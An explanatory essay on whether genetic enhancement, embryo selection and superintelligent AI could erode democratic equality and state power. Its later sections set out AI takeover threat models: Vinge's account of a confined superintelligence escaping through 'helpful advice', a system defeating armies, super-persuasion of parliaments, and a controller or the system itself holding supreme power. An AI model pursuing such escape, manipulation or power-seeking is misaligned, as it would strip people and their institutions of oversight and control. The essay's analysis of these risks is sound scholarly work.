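Democracies give every adult one vote even though some adults are much cleverer and healthier than others. Around the turn of the century, soon after Dolly the sheep was cloned, several American writers argued that this works only because the differences are fairly small, and that genetic engineering could make them large. They thought the state would still tax and police its citizens, unlike in the forecasts about the internet, but that citizens might stop regarding one another as equals. Critics replied that democracy has never depended on equal ability.

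### The case that enhancement would end equality

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton biologist Lee Silver thought that nobody could stop genetic enhancement, because parents would buy it for the same reason they pay for good schools. His *It's not the meek who will inherit* describes the United States in 2350, divided into the gene-enriched, or "GenRich", and the "Naturals". In the book, the GenRich are a tenth of the population and control the economy and the media, while the Naturals do low-paid work. The two classes are gradually becoming separate species. The United States still exists in this scenario, so its institutions have survived in form but lost their real power.

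In *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) argues more generally that political equality rests on the observation that human beings are much alike beneath their differences in culture and appearance. He points out that when the Declaration of Independence called all men equal in 1776, women and Black Americans had no political rights because the men in power thought they lacked the necessary intelligence or character. Rights spread as people realised that this was false. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1826 that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama fears that genetic engineering could produce both kinds of people. If rich parents bought genetic advantages for their children, human beings would no longer be so alike, and people might abandon the principle of political equality.

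Fukuyama thought longer lives would probably matter even more for politics than altered genes. People tend to form their political views by about age thirty and keep them, so politics often changes only when a generation dies. If people lived to 150, the same cohort could run a party or a supreme court for a century. This problem would arise even if everyone received the life-extending treatment.

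In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the health lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a treaty to prevent Silver's scenario. They argued that human rights depend on everyone belonging to a single species. They predicted a new species would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might attack first out of fear. Their treaty would require governments to ban any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. They thought equal access to enhancement was unrealistic when less than a tenth of the world's people had modern medical care.

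Their fear of violence is reasonable, but belonging to the same species does little to prevent it, as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs shows.

### Equal rights without equal abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a leading defender of transhumanism, the movement in favour of human enhancement. In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) divides Fukuyama's argument into three assumptions: that humans share a unique essence, that only beings with this essence deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubts the first but concentrates on the other two. A visitor from space who was conscious and could make moral choices would surely deserve rights without a human essence. If "essence" just means the capacity to make moral choices, a better memory or a longer life would not remove it. Liberal democracies promise equality under the law, which they can extend to people of very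 different abilities.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, responds to the prediction that human enhancement would lead to slavery and slaughter. Laws already stop citizens from enslaving one another, even though some are far stronger or more intelligent than others. Bostrom expects a continuous range of differently enhanced people who overlap with everyone else, rather than two separate species. The tallest 90 percent of the population don't band together to kill the shortest tenth, although they could. He also denies that respect for enhanced people would leave less for others, since giving rights to women and the poor did not cause an equal loss for others.

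The comparison with height is weaker than it looks, because tall people, unlike Silver's GenRich, don't attend their own schools or marry mainly one another. Aristocrats did live like that, and they dominated commoners for centuries without any biological advantage.

Bostrom's argument shows that enhanced and ordinary people could have equal rights without contradiction, but not that they would have them. Fukuyama may be wrong about what justifies equality but right about why people believe in it. If people accept one another as equals mainly because they seem alike, they could stop regarding equality as legitimate once they no longer seem alike.

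The sociologist James Hughes agreed that the market would spread enhancement unequally, but he wanted governments to pay for it rather than ban it. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) proposes including enhancement in national health insurance, so that all parents could give their children abilities equal to those of other children. Hughes expected governments to be able before long to guarantee everyone enough intelligence to be an active citizen. On this view, enhancement could make democracy work better. He also thought enhanced people would need protection because they would at first be a small and unpopular minority. *Humanism for personhood*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), rejects the link that Annas and colleagues made between rights and species, and calls their position "human-racism".

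Hughes's plan has a timing problem. A vaccine that reaches poor families ten years late still protects them, but nobody can go back and choose different genes for a ten-year-old. By the time the state paid for one generation of the technology, rich parents might be buying the next. National insurance would also do nothing for people in countries that could not afford it.

### Could enhanced people have a higher moral status?

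The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a different reason why enhanced people would not outrank others. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), he treats moral status, meaning how much a being counts morally in its own right, as a threshold rather than a scale. Anyone who can reason about how to act and be accountable to others has crossed the threshold and is a person. On this view, reasoning ten times better would not raise someone's moral status, just as a sixty-year-old is no more of a legal adult than a thirty-year-old.

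Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there may be a threshold above which beings would have a higher moral status than humans. A language school puts students of slightly different ability in the same class, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, all humans might have the same moral status, while beings far beyond the human range could have a higher one. Agar notes that we already recognise three levels, since we think rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more. He thinks it unlikely that the levels stop with us, because there is no known limit to how well a being could reason. He argues that we could not properly describe the next level, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning it required would already have reached it.

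The consequences would be alarming even if enhanced people behaved perfectly. Most people think it is wrong to kill a human in a medical experiment, however useful the experiment would be, but many accept such experiments on monkeys. Agar suspects that humans have this protection because no beings have a higher moral status. If so, beings with a higher status might be morally entitled to experiment on humans. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, since nobody has a duty to create them.

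This is a lot to infer from three levels (rocks, sheep and people). Agar compares the argument to inferring life elsewhere from the one planet known to have it, although he considers his own evidence stronger. Each higher level also seems to depend on a new kind of ability. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and people can also answer for their actions. Nobody has identified a further ability that would make the same sort of difference. Buchanan's view is therefore more plausible, although enhanced rulers might prefer Agar's because it would serve their interests.

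### Wikler's challenge

Equal moral status does not guarantee equal political rights. Children are persons too, but adults don't let them vote or sign most contracts because they don't consider children competent. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would stop enhanced people from saying the same about ordinary adults.

In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but not in a city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. The state then appoints guardians for people who cannot cope and takes away some of their rights for their own protection. If most people became much more intelligent, they might design mortgages, medical choices and tax rules that suited them but regularly ruined everyone else. Wikler concludes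 that they could then rightfully restrict ordinary people's rights for humanitarian reasons.

The same reasoning can apply to whole institutions. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that people usually think adults are entitled to set up political arrangements too complex for children to take part in. Greatly enhanced people might claim a similar right to replace parliaments with arrangements that ordinary adults could not follow.

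One reply is that the standard of competence should stay where it is. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent, but does not let enhanced people restrict those of ordinary adults. Wikler argues that a change of surroundings can make the same person incompetent, so this reply works only if the world stays simple enough for ordinary adults to manage. A better version would require enhanced people to keep ballots, contracts and public services usable by everyone, much as building codes require ramps.

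The comparison with children also fails in one important respect, because children grow up. Adults exclude them only for a time and were once excluded themselves, whereas ordinary adults would never outgrow their exclusion. Excluding ordinary adults would be more like denying the vote to a race or a sex. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) recounts how some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, while exempting men whose ancestors had been eligible to vote before 1867. Blodgett-Ford warns that discrimination could go either way. Ordinary people might deny that the most enhanced were human, or, if enhancement became normal, the enhanced might treat everyone else as disabled.

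Some democracies have recently relaxed the mental capacity requirements for voting. In 2018 Spain restored the vote to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities. Voters there evidently do not have to be good at choosing policies, so an enhanced majority could let unenhanced people keep the vote. But a right that depends on the majority's goodwill is not secure. While unenhanced people are still the majority, they can write their right to vote into the constitution, although a later majority might change the constitution.

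Overcoming Bias uses Wikler's case to ask whether anyone who thinks superior minds should run other people's lives would accept rule by minds far better than their own. The wider argument for rule by the knowledgeable raises the same question about machines.

### Moral enhancement for voters

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have the opposite worry, that democracy may fail if its citizens stay as they are. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. Voters are therefore reluctant to make sacrifices to limit climate change, because most of the benefits will go to strangers and future generations. Technology is also making it easier for a few people to kill millions. Persson and Savulescu think that moral education may not be enough and that liberal democracies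 should look for safe drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

*Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* objects to moral bioenhancement because the state would have to adopt a controversial ideal of good character. If tests could then reliably show that some people were morally better because of their biology, giving everyone an equal say would be harder to defend. Even a bogus test could help an authoritarian justify taking power.

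The treatment would also be hard to introduce, because the voters who care too little about the future would have to approve it. No suitable drug exists. Researchers once had hopes for the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to increase trust, but the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it could also make people favour their own group over outsiders.

### How much embryo selection can achieve

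Most of these arguments assume very large differences between people. The only genetic method now on sale for raising a child's intelligence is embryo selection, which produces much smaller ones. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), takes a few cells from each and analyses their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The average benefit, compared with picking an embryo at random, is approximately

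gain in IQ points = 15 × √(R²/2) × the expected maximum of n standard normal draws

IQ tests are designed to have a standard deviation of 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves it because the scores of embryos from the same parents have only about half the variance of scores in the general population. The last term is how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos usually is, about 1.54 for ten embryos. If the score predicts 5 percent of the variation, the gain is 15 × √0.025 × 1.54, or about 3.6 points.

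| Share of variation predicted (R²) | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos | Gain from 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos increases the gain by only about 60 percent, so better scores matter more. The bottom row is close to the limit if genes account for about half of the variation in IQ, as Fukuyama thought. Even then, choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than one standard deviation.

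Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. They also found that, in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers an average gain of more than six IQ points from ten embryos. By the formula, a gain that large requires a genetic score that predicts about 14 percent of the variation in IQ.

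Actual gains may be smaller. Scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in. They also work less well for people without European ancestry. Many patients never get ten usable embryos, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth.

A five-point gain would still matter at the top of the range. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of selected children with IQs above 130 would roughly double, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent. Over time, this could give rich families a larger share of places at elite universities and in senior government jobs. But a gain of this size would not produce anyone beyond the present human range, let alone a new species.

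The effect on a whole country would be tiny at first. IVF accounted for about 2.6 percent of American births in 2023. If all of those children gained five points, the average for all newborns would rise by 0.13 points.

Human generations are also long. A child conceived in December 2026 will be able to vote in 2045 and will be old enough to be president of the United States in 2062. If each generation gained five points, a gain of thirty would take six generations, or about 150 years. Scientists might shorten this by turning embryo cells into new eggs and sperm, which would allow several rounds of selection in a laboratory before anyone was born. The children eventually born would still have to grow up. Scientists have produced live mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but at the start of 2026 no human baby had been born that way.

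### Embryo screening and brain implants in 2026

Embryo screening for intelligence is legal and on sale in the United States. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight introduced services in 2025 that include IQ predictions. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to American companies.

Regulators could also allow screening in a way that would narrow inequality. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* considers letting parents avoid scores highly likely to lead to a significantly worse life, but not simply choose the highest. Such a rule would raise the bottom of the range more than the top.

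Gene editing could in principle go further than selection, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. No government has adopted the treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed, but more than 70 countries prohibit inheritable editing. IQ is also hard to raise this way, because it depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect.

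Brain implants could avoid the wait for a new generation, since adults can have them. Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and had about twenty trial participants by early 2026. The device reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, so that people with paralysis can move a cursor by thinking about it. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used another implant to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. These are major medical advances, but they restore abilities that most people already have, and no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.

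### Enhancing humans to keep pace with AI

Musk has long argued that people should enhance themselves so that AI does not leave them behind. He said in 2019 that even a benign AI would outpace humans, but that a fast enough brain-computer connection would let them "go along for the ride". He thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people convey information by typing or talking.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think the obstacle is the speed of thought itself. In 2024 they estimated that people type, talk and solve puzzles at only about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses take in about a billion. If thought is that slow, a faster connection between brain and computer would add little. An implant might instead tap brain activity that never reaches speech or movement, but nobody has shown that this would yield more usable thoughts.

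Musk's proposal also depends on the person continuing to contribute something to the combination. If an AI system could plan a budget better alone than with a person attached, governments and companies under competitive pressure would have a reason to disconnect the person. Even if the person stayed connected, an implant might make the system's advice easier to receive but no easier to judge.

Enhancement is therefore unlikely to transform politics before AI does. Embryo selection cannot put even modestly enhanced adults into office before the middle of the century, while AI systems already outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work. Enhancement could transform politics first if AI progress stalled for decades, or if someone found a drug or implant that greatly improved adult intelligence. AI might help discover one, but then AI would have become politically important first.

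If brain implants eventually let people keep up with AI, the first users would probably be rich or work for a powerful government. They could understand and direct systems that other citizens could not, and Fukuyama's question about what rights they would claim would arise within a few years instead of over several generations. Musk's remedy could keep some humans in power while leaving most people with no real say in government.

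## Superintelligence as a sudden source of supreme power, 1965 to 2026

Enhanced humans would need decades to grow up and reach high office, so governments would have time to respond. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that AI would give governments far less time. Once a machine could improve its own design, it might go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within months or even days. The machine, or whoever controlled it, could then overpower every existing institution.

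### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought that someone would probably build one before 2000 and that human survival depended on building one early.

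Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had overlooked the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

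Vinge thought that governments could not prevent superintelligence even if all of them feared it, because automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligent machine safely confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could think for a year while only about half a minute passed for the captors, and would eventually find some "helpful advice" that also led to escape. The captors could ignore all advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

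Nick Bostrom, who also defended human enhancement, gave this argument the political term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise stayed almost unnoticed. It could therefore leave parliaments in place, but no state under it would be fully sovereign.

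Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually. One possible route was a breakthrough in AI that gave one group a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. He pointed out that a singleton could end arms races, but also that a bad one would lack the neighbours that a badly run state today may lose out to or learn from.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that a single project was more likely to gain this advantage if AI went from human level to superintelligence quickly. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at about the same time.

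### The argument in five premises

Combined, these writers' claims give the following argument:

1. Someone will build AI that does AI research at least as well as the best humans, and governments will not prevent it.
2. That AI will improve AI so quickly that superintelligence follows within a few years at most.
3. When this happens, every rival will be too far behind the leading developer to match its system.
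4. A system with that lead could defeat or outwit any opponent, including its own country's army.
5. Whoever controls the system, possibly the system itself, will use this power or hold on to it.

If all five premises are true, human institutions will decide only what the controller allows. The argument fails if any premise is false. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give all five together only a 33 percent chance. Even if the argument fails, human institutions could lose power in other ways, such as a coup or a slow loss of influence.

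Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue more cautiously that extreme concentration of power is more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, though they don't predict that one group will end up with all of it. They also describe how AI could defeat an institution without violence. A "super-persuader" could talk almost any person or group into almost any position, so a parliament's consent would no longer show that its members had made the decision themselves. They suggest that consent might count only if the person giving it had a capable AI adviser.

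Countries often need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think it may be desirable for governments to be able to change constitutions and impose global rules much faster. They even say someone may need to be able to establish a singleton if nothing else would prevent a global catastrophe. But a constitution that officials can rewrite in a week is also easier to subvert.

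### How much a lead is worth

Premise 3, that rivals will be too far behind, depends on the size of the lead and the speed of progress. Suppose every developer's capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead. Then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

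| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The doubling time of about 3.5 months is for the length of task that recent AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It comes from a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, and is based only on coding tasks. The monthly rate is a conjecture by the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy might double every year or even every month once machines could match human minds.

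The formula assumes that all developers improve at the same steady rate. A leader that kept its best model to itself and used it for research might pull further ahead, while a rival that stole the model would catch up at once. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warned in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that leading AI companies' security is too weak to rule out such theft. He considers this dangerous, but it would make a single dominant developer less likely.

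The formula also treats capability as a single number. A system that can complete coding tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as powerful, and nobody knows what ratio would let one side defeat the other.

The leader's advantage also depends on its share of computing power. Suppose it has a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and strength is computing power multiplied by capability. The leader would need to be more than four times as capable as its rivals to outmatch them all combined. With a six-month lead, its capability would have to double in less than three months, and keep doubling at that rate. But this calculation may overstate how far quantity can make up for lower capability, since a thousand average chess players consulting one another would still lose to the best chess program.

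### Hanson's case for gradual growth

Hanson thinks AI could make growth extremely fast without giving one group control. In a 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that ability comes mostly from accumulating many small innovations, not from one great insight. In his view, any one project produces only a small share of these innovations and must get the rest from outside, where its rivals can get them too.

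Some historical evidence supports Hanson. He roughly estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The people who began each change gained a great deal, but none of them came to control the whole world. Britain industrialised first and acquired a vast empire, yet by 1900 both the United States and Germany produced more steel.

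The lead formula implies that a sudden gain in relative power requires the leader to speed up more than its imitators do, so Hanson's critics have to establish that this would happen. If AI made all research twelve times faster, the doubling time might fall from twelve months to one. But if rivals could also copy the leader twelve times faster, a six-month lead would shrink to two weeks, and the ratio would still be 1.4.

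Yudkowsky answered that humans came to dominate other apes through a modest change in their brains, not by trading innovations with them. A machine that could redesign its own mind might similarly leave everyone else behind. Developments since 2008 give each side some support. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would expect, but with a few general-purpose models instead of thousands of specialised programs.

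If Hanson is right, premise 3 fails, but human institutions are not necessarily safe. A parliament might struggle to govern an economy that doubled every month even if no single company or machine controlled it.

### An obedient superintelligence

Many warnings about artificial superintelligence (ASI) concern a machine that disobeys, but the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) argues that an aligned ASI, one that reliably did what its controllers intended, would also endanger democracy. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power that limits the damage any one person can do, and an obedient ASI would remove that limit for its controller.

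In the essay's scenario, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the system would defeat the army. Congress could order DARPA to hand over the system, but DARPA could refuse. Democracy would survive only by the controller's "grace", whether a democratic or a totalitarian state had built the system.

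The essay's first exception is slow progress. Democracy might survive if control of AI were widely distributed at every stage and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. According to the essay, this is unlikely because the best models need enormous computers and companies have strong reasons not to share them. Sharing would also make misuse easier.

In the other exception, the superintelligence protects democracy and refuses any order that would violate people's rights. It would have to be incorrigible on this point, meaning that nobody, including its makers, could change its commitment. Any mistake in their definition of democracy would therefore be permanent. A few people would still control the training, so lawmakers would have to require public audits before those people became too powerful to stop. The essay admits that nobody knows how such laws would work.

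The second exception protects democracy only in a limited sense, because voters could choose their government but could not overrule the machine that decided what counted as a violation. The essay also doesn't treat democracy as the ideal. It is mainly concerned with totalitarianism, and it warns that making democracy permanent could prevent people from finding something better.

One reader doubted that democracy would mean much even under a law-abiding superintelligence, since the system could manipulate public opinion to produce any result. Another replied that several AI systems might police one another's attempts at persuasion. A third, who was not American, pointed out that more than 95 percent of the world's people live outside the United States. If an American superintelligence stayed under Congress's control, Congress might become more powerful than ever while other countries' parliaments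 lost control over their own affairs.

### Nuclear weapons and other objections

Several readers compared superintelligence with the atomic bomb. One, replying to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* on another forum, argued that people had also expected nuclear weapons to lead inevitably to authoritarian rule, but that the result was dangerous, not totalitarian.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It did not force the Soviet Union to submit, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others, suggested threatening war to bring the bomb under international control. The American government did not try to rule the world, but it kept its bombs, so the case counts only partly against premise 5, that whoever holds supreme power will use it or hold on to it. The case also counts against premise 4, because bombs alone could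 not occupy or govern the Soviet Union.

Unlike nuclear weapons, a superintelligence could help to run a conquered country, and Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that it might lack the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain human governments. The nuclear precedent is also only partly reassuring. American democracy survived, but Congress lost any practical say over the most destructive act of war the country could commit. The president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress, because an enemy missile might arrive within half an hour.

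Another reader observed that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, did not seize power. But the government controlled those bombs, and it took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, whereas the head of the project in the DARPA scenario commands the weapon. The same reader thought DARPA would voluntarily hand the system over, or that officials would take control before it was finished. Either would stop the project head, but the president might then have power that neither Congress nor the courts could check.

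Critics also pointed out that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable rule. Data centres also depend on their host country for electricity and workers. These objections apply to premise 4, that the system could defeat any opponent. They are strongest against a system that exists only in a data centre and weaker against one that already commands many robots and weapons. A government could cut off the electricity only if it noticed the danger in time.

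Organisations also rarely act as one person. Staff can leak plans, sabotage equipment or refuse orders, as people have often done when their superiors tried to seize power illegally. This makes premise 5 less likely, but only while a project still depends on its staff.

### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed evidence on premise 2, that AI will rapidly improve AI, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth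 in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

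Doubling the speed of progress gives little support to premise 3 by itself. If the doubling time fell from twelve months to six, the ratio from a six-month lead would rise from 1.4 to 2. Reaching 64 would require progress at twelve times the original rate. Acceleration would support the premise more if it continued.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of its capability doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling needs the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number can fit within two years until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits progress. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes twelve months. If each needs three times as much, the first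 three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent AI research from accelerating further. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that simply extending a compounding trend would give superintelligence within a year. But a bottleneck that doesn't appear when research goes twice as fast could still appear when it goes ten times as fast.

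Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has doubled, or will probably double, the rate of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

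Experts who know this evidence still disagree widely, mainly about premise 2. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion within three years using a fixed stock of computers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 percent.

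METR's figures are less informative about premise 4, because defeating an army and governing a country are not well-defined tasks whose results a computer can check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses a reader who used AI at work every day and had not seen the gains Patel described. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that the models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. A system superhuman at AI research might eventually overcome this weakness, but it might first need practical experience it could not get inside a data centre.

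Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. If he is right, governments have about fourteen years to adapt, far less than the time Parliament had to adapt to industrialization.

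## What happens when states no longer need their citizens

Human institutions could lose power even if AI improves gradually and nobody uses it to overpower a government. Several writers argue that governments respond to ordinary people largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army. If machines filled these roles, people might keep voting while governments had less and less reason to care how they voted. The argument builds on older research into why nineteenth-century elites shared power and why dictatorships with oil tend to last.

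### Why elites gave poor people the vote

In the nineteenth century, rich men who controlled parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who would probably use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to avoid revolution. In its model, a poor majority can overthrow a rich elite and take its property, but some of that property is destroyed in the revolt. Revolt is therefore worthwhile only in some years, such as during a slump. In those years the elite can calm the poor by taxing itself and giving them the money, but they know it may stop once the danger passes. The vote is a more convincing offer because it lets the majority set taxes in quiet years too.

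Suppose the elite pays the poor 10 units in any year when they could revolt and nothing in other years, and that a revolt would bring the poor 40 units over ten years. If they can revolt this year but, on average, in only one of every ten later years, they can expect 10 units now and about 9 over the next nine years. That total of 19 is less than 40, so they revolt. With the vote they could collect 10 units every year, or 100 in all, so they would accept it instead of revolting. But if they could revolt in nine years out of ten, they could expect about 91 units without the vote, and the elite could keep power by paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why imperial Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

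British history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first Reform Act after years of riots, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to give the vote to better-off workers, but most MPs saw no need. A sharp economic slump followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Reform Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite also played a part, especially in votes for women.

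*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the two economists' 2006 book, adds force to the elite's options. Suppose a society produces 100 units a year and its elite wants to lose as little as possible. Reform would cost the elite 30 units, and repression would cost 35, mostly in pay for police and soldiers. Doing nothing would bring a 50 percent chance of a revolt that costs the elite 80 units, an expected loss of 40. The elite therefore chooses reform.

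| Situation | Cost of reform | Cost of repression | Expected cost of doing nothing | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human police and soldiers | 30 | 35 | 40 | Reform |
| Cheap automated policing | 30 | 5 | 40 | Repression |
| Revolt also very unlikely to happen | 30 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |

If automated policing reduces the elite's loss from repression to 5, the elite represses, even though its loss from reform has not increased. If machines also reduce the chance of a revolt to 5 percent, the expected loss from doing nothing falls to 4, so the elite can ignore people's demands.

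These invented figures leave out any concern the elite might have for other people, and that concern could matter more in a richer society. In the second row, reform costs 25 units more than repression, which is a quarter of the society's output. If AI raised output to 1,000 units and both costs stayed the same, the difference would be only 2.5 percent of output. Even a mildly generous elite might then pay for everyone's welfare, but it would not need to give anyone a say in government.

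In a country where everyone can already vote, an elite would have to take power back, not just refuse to share it. The 2000 model assumes that this cannot happen, but it happened in France. All Frenchmen gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 the parliament took it away from 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon restored it when he seized power in 1851, but he then had his officials steer elections towards the government's candidates, which took away most of the power the vote should have given.

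### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Oil provides a partial test of the argument, because a government funded by oil sales needs little from its people. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Its ruler can keep taxes low, buy supporters and pay a loyal army, and so resist demands for democracy. Researchers count this among the harms of the "resource curse".

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute that the resource curse exists. They argue that earlier studies did not separate the effects of oil from those of other differences between countries. For example, a badly organised state might both fail to develop other industries and fail to become democratic. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose, with country fixed effects to set aside each country's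 permanent characteristics. They found no evidence that they did. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them.

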